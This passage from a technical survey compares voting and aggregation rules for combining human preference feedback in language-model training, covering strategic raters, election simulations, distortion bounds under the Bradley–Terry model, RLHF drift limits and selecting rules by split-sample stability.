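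The theoretical price is higher. Allouah and colleagues guarantee that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if the number of raters per item exceeds

(8/L) · (largest gap between true values / smallest gap)²

For the four items above, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the guarantee requires more than 128/L raters, or 1,280 with L = 0.1. Halving L doubles that number. Mehestan did well in the simulations with far fewer raters, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

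Limiting each rater's influence reduces the damage from misreporting but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. In the 100-rater contest, one person can move a response's mean by at most 0.1 points, and that was enough to make B win. The tests used random malicious scores, which are easier to resist than scores chosen to produce a particular result. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their method is strategyproof. A limit on each account protects the result only if one person can't open many accounts.

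### Do raters actually misreport?

Research on strategic feedback mostly assumes that raters misreport instead of measuring whether they do. For example, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs a scheme for workers whose feedback repeatedly updates a model, and assumes that these workers are selfish. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, annotators are strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". Paid raters may rarely understand it. A contractor usually doesn't know how the developer combines ratings or how other people answered, and seldom gains anything if the model learns to favor one answer over another. The contractor's clearest incentives are to finish quickly and to satisfy whoever checks the work.

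Evidence from another setting suggests that people adapt to what they think a system rewards. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI system assesses them, because they believe AI values analytical traits. But those people were describing themselves and had something to gain from the assessment. The finding makes strategic rating more plausible when raters have a personal stake, but doesn't show how common it is.

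Users of a public system are more likely to have such a stake, and some people manipulate online platforms on a large scale. Allouah and colleagues mention that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Anonymous users are also harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers aren't feasible for them. It proposes showing each user responses from two models, one known to be better, and treating a preference for the better model's response as a sign of careful rating. This could catch careless raters, but someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless too. A strategic user could also avoid detection by answering honestly except on the one subject they want to influence.

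Developers can also use payments to encourage honest ratings. Rawat lists several schemes for questions with no checkable answer, including some that pay raters based on how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, which can reward dishonesty. If 60% of people prefer A, a rater who prefers B earns the payment 60% of the time by saying A and only 40% of the time by telling the truth. More elaborate schemes avoid this by also asking raters to predict what others will say and rewarding answers that are more common than predicted.

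Ratings alone can't show how much strategic rating there is. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters skew harm scores in one direction without any sign of a plan, so a skew isn't evidence of strategy. A developer could learn more from an experiment that randomly divides raters into two groups and has both judge the same responses. Only one group would be told how the ratings will change the model. If that group gave more extreme scores, or gave lower ranks to the strongest rivals of its favourite responses, the difference would measure how much strategic rating the explanation caused.

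## Testing rules in simulation: voter models, noise and strategy

We can't tell from real feedback which rule has the lowest regret, because nobody knows the raters' true utilities or which raters misreported. In a simulation, the programmer chooses each voter's utilities, so the regret of every choice is known exactly, but the results depend on how the programmer models the voters.

### How a simulation measures regret

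Most simulations repeat the same steps thousands of times:

1. Draw each voter's utility for each candidate from a *voter model*, an assumption about what people want.
2. Turn the utilities into ballots, such as rankings or scores from 0 to 5.
3. Add random errors to the ballots, or let some voters misreport.
4. Apply every rule to the same ballots.
5. Compare the true average utility of each rule's winner with that of the best candidate.

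The average difference in the last step is the rule's average regret. Regret depends on the units of utility, so many authors convert it into *voter satisfaction efficiency*:

(utility of the chosen candidate − utility of a random pick) / (utility of the best candidate − utility of a random pick)

A rule that always finds the best candidate has an efficiency of 100%, and one that does only as well as a random pick has 0%. Choosing A in the five-rater example has an efficiency of (4.6 − 5.0)/(7.2 − 5.0) = −18%, because A is worth less than a random pick.

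Random errors in the ballots can make majority rules perform better in a simulation than they would with perfect ballots. Suppose each score in the five-rater table has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and ignore the ends of the scale. The mean still puts B above A about 98% of the time. A majority vote always favours A without errors, but with them A wins only 26% of the time. Each of the three raters who prefer A by one point scores A higher with a probability of just 64%, while the two who prefer B by eight points almost always score B higher. Because errors reverse weak preferences much more often than strong ones, the average regret of the vote between A and B falls from 2.6 to about 0.7.

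### Independent utilities reward scores

The simplest voter model draws every utility independently, for example as a random number between 0 and 1. All rankings are then equally likely for every voter, an assumption known as *impartial culture*. Voters' preferences are unrelated, and one candidate is better than another only by chance.

This model favours score-based methods, and the size of the advantage is easy to calculate. With enough voters, choosing the candidate with the most points captures a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between one voter's points and that voter's utilities, both measured from the voter's own average. If voters report their utilities unchanged, the correlation is 1. With five candidates, Borda points relative to the average are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a voter's utilities from worst to best average 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Multiplying the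 two lists and adding up gives 10/6. The squared points add up to 10, and the squared deviations of the utilities add up to 1/3 on average, so the correlation is

(10/6) / √(10 × 1/3) = 0.913

For range-normalised scores it is 0.966, since stretching the scores hides how much each voter cares about the outcome.

These values closely match the results of Warren Smith, who favours plain score voting and compared methods by simulating elections. Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* reports two of Smith's 720 models. In the first, 20 voters with random utilities chose among five candidates, and Smith averaged the results over 4 million elections. The efficiency was 96.7% for the mean, 91.3% for Borda, 85.2% for a Condorcet-consistent method and 67.6% for plurality, which picks the candidate that most voters rank first. The match suggests that Smith's honest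 voters stretched their scores, which would explain why the mean fell short of 100%.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. When 20 people have independent utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, the best of five candidates beats a random one by only about 0.75 points per voter, so Borda's shortfall against the mean is about 0.04 points. With 1,000 voters, the best candidate's advantage over a random one shrinks to about 0.11 points, because independent tastes average out and the candidates are almost tied.

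In the second model, 50 voters had utilities based on two issues. The methods ranked in the same order, with the mean at 94.7%, Borda at 90.0% and the Condorcet method at 85.4%.

When every voter exaggerates, Shentrup's results for the first model drop to 79.0% for the mean, 53.3% for Borda, 42.6% for the Condorcet method and 39.1% for plurality. Shentrup, who argues for score voting, takes this as strong evidence that it is the least susceptible of these methods to strategy. But a majority vote between two candidates picked at random would give the same figure as plurality. The better of two random candidates captures about 48% of the possible gain, and a majority vote of 20 people captures about 81% of that, or 39% overall. So the strategic voters appear to concentrate on two front-runners who are no better than the other candidates. A voter who ranks one front-runner first and the other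 last has to put a better third candidate between them, whereas a score voter can give that candidate full marks too. If the front-runners had been good candidates, as they often are, the ranking methods would have lost less.

### Shared standards, distances and surveys

The *Mallows model* assumes the opposite, that there is one true order. *Objective Social Choice* (Pitis and Zhang, 2020) describes it as Condorcet's model of noisy votes, except that a voter whose answers form a cycle draws a new set of answers. With three candidates and a 70% chance of getting each pair right, a voter reports the true order 43% of the time, each of the two orders with one pair reversed 19% of the time, and the complete reverse 3% of the time. With many voters, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule find the true winner, so this model can't be used to test what a rule does when people want different things.

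Pitis and Zhang use a richer model, in which voters have seen different amounts of evidence about the same truth, to derive how much weight each voter should get. If one voter has four times as much evidence as another about both options, the first voter's reported difference in quality should count four times as much, but a simple vote for one option should count only about twice as much.

*Spatial models* place voters and candidates at points in a space of issues, and a candidate's utility to a voter falls with the distance between them. Condorcet methods do well in these models. Suppose voters are spread evenly in all directions around a centre. Voters prefer x to y if they are on x's side of the line halfway between the two. If x is nearer the centre, its side contains the centre and more than half the voters. The candidate nearest the centre therefore beats every other candidate by majority.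 In a bell-shaped population, that candidate is also closest to the voters on average, so the Condorcet winner is also the utility optimum. With a finite number of voters this is only approximately true, but conflicts like the one between A and B in the five-rater table are rare.

In a clustered model, voters form groups around different points, which breaks the symmetry. Wolk and colleagues built theirs because they believed that impartial culture produces too many majority cycles and ordinary spatial models produce too few. Their program draws the issues and their importance, sorts the issues into sets, and then groups the voters separately within each set. Two people can therefore belong to the same group on one set of issues and to different groups on another. Raters can similarly agree about accuracy but split over length, though the model's details come from assumptions about politics.

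Researchers can also take utilities from surveys in which people rate politicians. Survey answers contain real patterns of agreement and disagreement, but using them as utilities assumes that one person's 70 out of 100 means the same as another's.

### Six voter models and 54 rules

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, compared 54 rules under six voter models to see which results depend on the model. Two models used survey data. The German Politbarometer, which asks people to rate politicians, supplied 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 surveys, and the American National Election Studies supplied another 847. The other four were impartial culture, spatial models with one and eight dimensions, and a model that makes every division of the voters among the six possible rankings equally likely. An urn that starts with one ball for each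 ranking can simulate this last model. Each voter draws a ball, then returns it with another for the same ranking, so the second voter has a 2/7 chance of agreeing with the first, compared with 1/6 under impartial culture.

The researchers recorded two figures for each rule. Efficiency here is the share of elections in which honest voting selects the candidate with the highest total utility. Unlike voter satisfaction efficiency, it counts choosing a close second as a complete failure. Resistance to strategy is the share of elections in which no group of voters could elect someone they all prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else stays honest.

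In the Politbarometer elections, the mean of the raw ratings had an efficiency of 100% because the ballots were also the utilities, but it was resistant to strategy in only 18% of elections. When voters stretched their ratings to the full scale, efficiency fell to 95.5% and resistance rose to 70%. Much of the raw mean's vulnerability therefore came from voters who had left part of the scale unused. Borda had an efficiency of 95.4%, and minimax (here equivalent to ranked pairs) had 95.2%. These small differences in efficiency deserve little weight because some of the elections share the same voters and politicians. Resistance varied far more, at 62% for Borda and 85% for minimax.

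The efficiencies are close because most of these elections have a Condorcet winner, who is usually also the best candidate. When there is a Condorcet winner, all Condorcet-consistent rules choose that candidate, and Borda and the mean usually do too. If a developer's raters were honest and disagreed about as much as Germans did about their politicians, the developer would lose very little average utility by choosing any of these rules.

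*Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of those votes to the voter's next choice. It had a resistance of 98% and an efficiency of 94.5%. Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. That raised efficiency to 95.2% without reducing resistance.

Adding the same check to the mean of stretched ratings raised its resistance from 70% to 81% and lowered its efficiency by only 0.3 points. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that the check can't create a new opportunity for manipulation, as long as a majority voting together could always elect its preferred candidate under the original rule. If the original winner is safe from manipulation, no majority prefers another candidate, because that majority could have elected them. So no other candidate is the Condorcet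 winner, and misreporting can't make one, since the voters who prefer a rival to the winner already rank that rival higher.

Scores can also decide how to break a cycle. One rule in the study works like minimax but measures each defeat by how many more points the winning side gave its candidate. With stretched ratings, it combined an efficiency of 95.2% with a resistance of 90%. (Green-Armytage proposed this rule in 2004, so it isn't a neutral choice of test case.)

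Resistance scores were very similar under the two surveys, the eight-dimensional spatial model and the urn model. Impartial culture and the one-dimensional model gave different results, but there are reasons to distrust both. Impartial culture makes elections unrealistically close. In one dimension, there is always a Condorcet winner, and nobody ranks a candidate in the middle last. Under five of the six models, a rule that awards fixed points for each place, as Borda does, was the most efficient of those that used only rankings, though in the American survey it tied with two others. Under the one-dimensional model, Condorcet-consistent rules did better.

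*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) compared eight voting rules using a spatial model, impartial culture and the American surveys. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable to strategic voting, and Borda, score voting and two other rules were the most vulnerable. Borda also most often let a losing candidate get a preferred winner elected just by entering the race. Near-copies in a batch of responses can have the same effect, even though nobody enters them on purpose.

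### Different measures, opposite verdicts on instant runoff

In *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Mathematica reached a very different conclusion about instant runoff, which came last with plurality on every measure. They simulated more than half a million US Senate elections, also based on the American National Election Studies, and varied the number of candidates, the degree of polarisation, the type of primary and how many voters left their rankings incomplete. Condorcet-consistent rules consistently did better than the others and differed little from one another.

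Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measures. The Mathematica team tested whether each rule elected centrist, representative and majority-preferred winners. It also tested whether the rule resisted spoilers, which are losing candidates whose presence changes the result. These tests suit Condorcet methods, because a Condorcet winner is majority-preferred by definition and is usually centrist when voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Of the eight rules, only Copeland never failed the spoiler test. The team did not test strategic voting, where instant runoff does best.

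### Does misreporting pay on average?

Wolk and colleagues measure how much voters gain from strategy, rather than how often it could succeed. In each election, they change the ballots of voters who might use a particular strategy, one at a time, starting with the voter who has the most to gain. They stop when the winner changes and record how much the last voter gained or lost, as a share of the difference in value between that voter's favourite and the average candidate. If the winner never changes, the gain is zero. Suppose the voter's favourite is worth 10 and the average candidate 6, and the strategy replaces a winner worth 6 with one worth 8. The gain is 2/4 = 50%. If this happens in one election out of 25 and the winner stays the same in the others, the average incentive is 2%.

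The simulation covered 10,000 elections, each with six candidates and 101 voters who had slightly inaccurate polls to guide them. The incentive to abandon one's favourite for a stronger candidate was 14% under plurality and 3% under instant runoff. Under approval voting, where voters mark each candidate as acceptable or not, the incentive to draw the line between the two front-runners was 10%. Under STAR, the incentive to raise one's scores without changing their order was 2%. Under a version of minimax limited to the Smith set, every strategy tested lost more than it gained.

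Green-Armytage and colleagues found that a group could manipulate minimax in 15% of the Politbarometer elections. The two results are compatible because burying a rival can work when the group knows everyone else's ballot, yet not be worth the risk for voters who have only a poll and might elect someone they dislike. Raters on a website usually know even less than these voters did.

The same version of minimax and STAR had the highest voter satisfaction efficiency of the methods in the main comparison, and the broad pattern held when the number of candidates and the voter model changed. But the study modelled voting strategies for seven methods, which don't include the plain mean or Borda, so it can't establish how those two compare with Condorcet methods. The authors also have a stake in the result. Wolk's campaign for STAR grew partly out of simulations that Jameson Quinn, a co-author,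 published in 2017, although according to the paper, Quinn had hoped to find support for methods like majority judgment instead. Those first simulations also helped determine STAR's 0–5 scale, because it produced clearly better winners than coarser scales, while finer scales added less and less.

### How much agreement makes a rule safe?

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses a model with one parameter, θ, which is the share of voters who have the same ranking. The rest rank the candidates at random. Each voting rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, some group can almost always manipulate the result when θ is below the threshold, and almost never can when θ is above it.

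The threshold for minimax takes only a few lines to derive. Let c be the candidate at the top of the shared ranking. Supporters of a rival d want to bury c below a third candidate e. They can't influence the voters who prefer c to both d and e, so c is safe if those voters outnumber the ones who prefer d to c. Among the random voters, a third put c above both and half put d above c. The condition is therefore

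θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2

which holds when θ is more than 1/7, or about 14%. Ranked pairs has the same threshold. Under Copeland, what matters is whether c keeps a majority over e. The left side then has to exceed one half, which requires θ to be more than 1/4. Copeland withstood burying in the earlier contest with 100 raters, but with five or more candidates it is easier to manipulate than minimax.

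Borda's threshold is (m − 2)/(m + 1), where m is the number of candidates. It rises from 25% with three candidates to 50% with five and 70% with nine, because burying a rival takes more points from them in a longer ranking. Instant runoff has a threshold of zero, so any shared tendency protects it in a large electorate.

Durand tested these predictions on Netflix ratings and on data from political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates. Scoring films, as people did in the Netflix data, is closer to rating responses than voting in an election is. With five candidates, the predicted order of the rules closely matched the observed order in both datasets, apart from two less common rules. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant runoff less than 12% of the time for any number of candidates. The study covers only ranking-based rules, which excludes the mean, the median and STAR. The thresholds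 also describe large electorates and wouldn't apply to a panel of five raters.

The table shows the main figures. Each study uses its own voters and measures, so figures are directly comparable only within a column. The exception is Shentrup's two efficiency columns, which can be compared with each other because they use the same model, one with honest voters and the other with strategic voters.

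| Rule | Shentrup: efficiency, honest voters | Shentrup: efficiency, strategic voters | Green-Armytage and colleagues: best candidate wins | Green-Armytage and colleagues: no group can gain | Durand: threshold, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, raw utilities | – | – | 100% | 18% | – |
| Mean, scores stretched | 96.7% | 79.0% | 95.5% | 70% | – |
| Borda | 91.3% | 53.3% | 95.4% | 62% | 50% |
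| Minimax (Shentrup: another Condorcet method) | 85.2% | 42.6% | 95.2% | 85% | 14% |
| Copeland | – | – | – | – | 25% |
| Instant runoff | 78.5% | 39.1% | 94.5% | 98% | 0% |
| Condorcet check, then instant runoff | – | – | 95.2% | 98% | – |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 39.1% | 90.3% | 77% | 23% |
| Random dictatorship | – | – | 51.8% | 100% | – |

In the last column, lower is better.

### Juries of simulated raters

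In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes fitting a small reward model to each rater and having a jury of these models vote on several candidate responses whenever the system has to answer. The developer can change the voting rule or the jury without retraining the language model.

Freedman tested this with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each rater had weights on six moral dimensions, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Freedman estimated these weights from 20 comparisons per rater, using the Bradley–Terry model. The estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true rewards, depending on the century. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to three questions, and Freedman redrew each jury 200 times.

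When all the jurors came from one century, plurality, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question in three. These are the most frequent winners for the mixed juries, by response number, with the share of the 200 draws that each one won:

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
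|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

Borda and Copeland chose the same response each time, and over all twelve combinations of jury and question, their most frequent winners differed only once. The rules split between these two, which use every pairwise comparison, and the two that count first places. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the draws, so most juries from the same population chose a different response.

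Freedman prefers instant runoff because adding a near-duplicate response doesn't change its result. The experiment doesn't show that instant runoff gives people better answers, since it compares which responses win, not their average utility. It also leaves out the mean, because the jurors submit only rankings. Freedman chose the raters' weights by hand and acknowledges that the test is too small for general conclusions about when the voting rule matters.

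### Where elections and feedback data differ

An election simulation normally measures regret for the people who voted, and there are often a hundred or more of them. A developer has perhaps three to five raters per response and wants the result to suit many users who rated nothing. Suppose that 60% of users have the tastes of raters 1 to 3 in the original table and 40% have the tastes of raters 4 and 5. B is then the best response for users . If the developer draws five raters at random, the results are:

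| | Chance of choosing A | Average regret for users | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five raters | 8% | 0.20 | 91% |
| Majority of five raters | 68% | 1.77 | 19% |
| Mean of a very large panel | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 2.6 | −18% |

With only five raters, the mean loses some of its advantage, because a panel sometimes includes nobody who dislikes A. The majority vote does better with five raters than with thousands, because a small panel sometimes has a majority that prefers B. A simulation with 5,000 voters can't show either effect. If the raters' scores were less trustworthy, the mean would lose more of its advantage.

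Most election models also lack near-identical candidates. Spatial simulations usually draw each candidate separately, so two rarely land in almost the same place. Language models do produce near-copies, and these could greatly widen differences between rules that are tiny in the Politbarometer elections. A simulation for feedback data should first draw a few distinct answers and then several slightly different copies of each.

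The largest difference is that a reward model also has to generalise to responses that nobody has rated. The simulations in the earlier section on reward-model training include a fitted reward, but they test different ways of learning from comparisons. None of these studies compares the regret of a reward model trained on average scores with that of one trained on the results of a Condorcet rule.

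Such a test wouldn't need new theory. The simulated raters' utilities could depend on features of the text, which different clusters of raters would weigh differently. A few raters would judge each response, some of them carelessly or strategically, and each batch would include near-copies of some responses. One reward model would learn from mean scores and the other from majority labels or a ranked-pairs order, with the same raters and budget for both. The experimenter would then train a language model on each reward model and measure the average utility that people outside the rater pool get from its new responses. The experimenter would also have to vary how strongly training optimizes for the reward, because a rule that wins under weak optimization could lose when stronger optimization magnifies its errors.

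## Weighing average regret against robustness

Until someone runs such a test, a developer has to choose a rule on the existing evidence, and the choice depends on what the developer wants from the rule. There are three reasonable demands:

- Average regret should be low for the disagreements that raters usually have.
- No population of raters, however unusual, should produce a very bad result.
- Raters should have little to gain by misreporting.

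A rule with low average regret can still do badly on some prompts. Suppose one rule has a regret of 0.1 on 99 prompts and 9 on the hundredth, while another has a regret of 0.5 on all of them. The first rule has a lower average regret, 0.19, but its worst regret is 18 times as high. If the hundredth prompt is about a drug overdose, most developers would prefer the second rule.

Different rules also do best on different demands. The mean has no regret when scores are honest and comparable, but a single exaggerator changed its choice in the contest with 100 raters. Nobody can manipulate random dictatorship, but it had a regret of 0.74 in the same contest. Maximal lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee when each rater makes only one comparison. In the original five-rater table, though, they always choose A, with a regret of 2.6.

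### Equal win rates, different averages

Worst cases matter most when a developer has only comparisons, because very different populations can give the same answers. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness β of 5. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 then chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. Here is a population with two groups:

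| | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 19.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Group 2 | 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 50.0% |

A's average utility is about two and a half times B's, but the vote is a tie. If we exchange the values of A and B in both groups, the vote is still a tie, although B now has the higher average. If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, the two populations produce the same data, and adding raters doesn't help tell them apart.

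This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. Group 1's gap of 1 raises the chance of choosing A by 49 percentage points above an even split, while Group 2's gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing B by 12 points. So a preference ten times as strong has only four times the effect on the vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any curve that isn't a straight line. With a straight line, the margin would be proportional to the difference in average utility, and the developer could pick the winner.

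If a single rater compared the same pairs many times, with independent errors each time, we could tell how far apart all the responses are. The difficulty comes from combining answers from many people who each answer once and care to different degrees.

### What more answers per rater add

Extra assumptions can supply some of the missing information. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that every rater's weight vector has the same length, and that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

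We can see why by considering random questions, where the difference between two responses is a vector in a random direction. We reverse the vector if the rater prefers the other response. For any one rater, the average of these vectors points in the same direction as the rater's weights. Because all the weight vectors have the same length, averaging over raters gives the direction of the average weights, which is enough to rank responses by average utility.

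This depends heavily on the assumption of equal length. Under that assumption, if group 2 barely cares about the difference between A and B, its members must care more about some other feature, which will show in their answers to other questions. The assumption also gives too much weight to raters who are nearly indifferent to everything, as range normalisation does.

One comparison per rater still can't show how unequally a response serves people. Suppose half the raters want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about tone. In another population, half want a warmer tone, half want a cooler one, and nobody cares about detail. Every comparison splits the raters evenly in both populations. To tell the populations apart, the developer can ask each rater to compare two pairs of responses, one where the more detailed response is slightly warmer and one where it is slightly cooler. Raters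 who care only about detail will choose the more detailed response both times or neither time, while those who care only about tone will choose it once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the whole distribution of weights. So does a single comparison if the rater also says whether the preference is strong. A developer can then penalise unequal results, for example by ranking responses by

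average utility − α · standard deviation of utility

Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but with α = 0.5 the divisive response falls to 1.5.

Without assumptions of this kind, two answers per rater may not be enough. If every rater in the table above compares A and B twice, with fresh errors each time, 31% choose A both times and 31% choose B both times. Both figures would be the same if the values of A and B were exchanged, so they don't show which is higher. After a third comparison, 24% have chosen A every time and 19% have chosen B every time, which suggests that A has the higher value. That difference reaches two standard errors with about 860 raters. Real people may also remember their earlier answers.

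Asking for the best of three responses can also help. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that, under suitable conditions, such questions identify almost everything about a population that pairwise choices leave undetermined. For example, suppose that raters are also shown a response B′ that each of them values exactly as much as B, and that they choose each response with a probability proportional to exp(β · utility). A gets 38.3% of the choices, or 36.3% with the values exchanged, even though every pair splits evenly in both populations. Detecting such a small difference takes thousands of answers.

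Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can indicate how strong a preference is and take no extra effort to record. But comparable scores would be a much more direct way to answer the question, since the averages in the table are mean scores.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost because of missing information. They assume that each rater has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and follows the Bradley–Terry model. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under the rule. A distortion of 2 means that the rule can deliver as little as half of the best achievable average utility.

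They prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited raters. At β = 5 this is 2.53. The proof uses the population in the table but adds many more responses that everyone values exactly as much as B. All pairs split evenly, so no rule can find A more reliably than a random pick does. With 100 responses, a random pick delivers an average utility of 0.081 instead of 0.199, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of responses grows and group 2's value for B shrinks towards zero.

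Maximal lotteries match this limit exactly, but Borda doesn't. These are the figures for three levels of sharpness, using the formulas that Gölz and colleagues prove:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best possible guarantee, achieved by maximal lotteries | Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 6.4 |
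| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | between 8.0 and 25 |

For large β, the best guarantee grows like β/2, while Borda's distortion lies between roughly β and β²/4. The guarantee is better when raters are noisier, because a low β makes the curve nearly straight over the relevant range, but the developer then needs more comparisons to measure the win rates. Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic rater would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34.

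The proof for maximal lotteries replaces the curve with straight lines. Take β = 5 and let d be a rater's utility for x minus their utility for y. As d rises from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing x stays below a line that starts at one half with a slope of 1.25, the curve's steepest slope. For negative d, the chance stays below the line joining the curve's values at −1 and 0, which has a slope of 0.493. Since utilities are never negative, the two lines together give

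chance of choosing x over y − ½ ≤ 1.25 · utility of x − 0.493 · utility of y

This holds for every rater, so it also holds for averages over all raters. Let y be the response with the highest average utility and draw x from the maximal lottery. By definition, the lottery doesn't lose to y on average, so the left side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times the lottery's.

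Borda gives a weaker guarantee because its winner only has to do well against the average opponent and may lose to the best response. The argument therefore applies the inequality twice, first to compare the Borda winner with the average response and then to compare the average response with the best one, which squares the factor to 6.4.

More comparisons per rater don't improve the guarantee for either rule. Gölz and colleagues lower A's appeal very slightly, so that it narrowly loses to every other response, and both rules then avoid it. A rule can benefit from extra answers only if it uses the fact that they came from the same person.

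### When training has to stay near the starting model

These guarantees assume that training can move the model to any response. In practice, developers limit how far it drifts, and Gölz and colleagues show that the limit can make ordinary RLHF much worse. Here is a version of their example with β = 5:

| | Share of raters | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93.7% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 6.3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
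| Average utility | | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.937 |

J is by far the best response, but suppose the starting model almost never writes it and the drift limit keeps it rare. The model can still shift probability freely between G and H. About 69% of raters prefer G to H, and G's average utility is three times H's.

But suppose J appears 20 times as often in the comparison data as either of the others. The rewards of G and H then depend mostly on how often they beat J. Because of the minority, H beats J 6.9% of the time, while G beats it only 4.8% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives H the higher reward, and training moves the model to H.

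In a version with β = 10, the average utility of G is about 220 times that of H, although J then has to appear thousands of times as often as the others. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with β, and that direct preference optimisation has the same problem. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. They give the same warning about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits the Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons of language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

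Nash learning avoids the failure because it compares responses that the model can generate, which here are G and H. At β = 5, its distortion relative to the best model within the same drift limit is at most 2.53, whatever the starting model, drift limit or method of choosing pairs.

The exponential loss requires comparison data that differ greatly from the model's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, and they describe RLHF in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) The conference version of the second paper concentrates on the mismatch between the data and the starting model. Developers who keep using a reward model can reduce the mismatch by collecting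 comparisons of the current model's responses.

### Why worst cases can mislead

Older work on distortion gives a reason for caution about worst-case guarantees. It assumes that raters never make random errors, so comparisons carry no information about strength of preference. Under that assumption, plurality has the best guarantee of any rule that doesn't use chance, while Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues call such recommendations unnatural. In the simulated elections, plurality delivered clearly less average utility than Borda or the Condorcet-consistent rules.

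A ratio can also be high when regret is low. In the population behind the 2.53 limit, the ratio is highest when group 2's value for B is close to zero. Group 1 must then be tiny to keep the vote even, so A's average is also close to zero and regret is small. With very many responses, regret peaks at about 0.21, when group 2 values B at about 0.35, and the ratio there is 2.0. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the first table changes no comparison and no regret, but it lowers the ratio of A's average to B's from 2.5 to 1.2.

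Real raters don't usually split evenly on every pair while one small group cares ten times as much as everyone else. When most raters agree about which response is best, the rules mostly give the same result, and their guarantees are little help in choosing between them.

The best argument for worst-case bounds is that a language model answers so many prompts that it will encounter some unusual populations nobody simulated in advance. This is a good reason to prefer maximal lotteries to Borda when the two look equally good on typical data, though it hardly justifies giving up a method that does better on the developer's own prompts.

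### Choosing the rule that gives the steadiest results

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing a rule by testing several on the ratings themselves:

1. List the rules that would be acceptable.
2. Split the raters at random into two groups.
3. Apply each rule to both groups separately and count the pairs of responses that the two results put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either result counts as half.
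4. Average over many splits, and choose the rule with the lowest count.

The idea resembles an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of those accepted. A better justification is statistical: if several estimates are all right on average, the one that varies least between samples is also the most accurate. In experiments by Berker and colleagues, when the rankings came from a known model of errors, the method picked the maximum likelihood rule for that model. The method was also one of four winners of a 2024 competition that scored rules by the utility they gave voters. Although the team hadn't tuned it for that measure, it achieved 99.71% of the utility of a rival designed for it.

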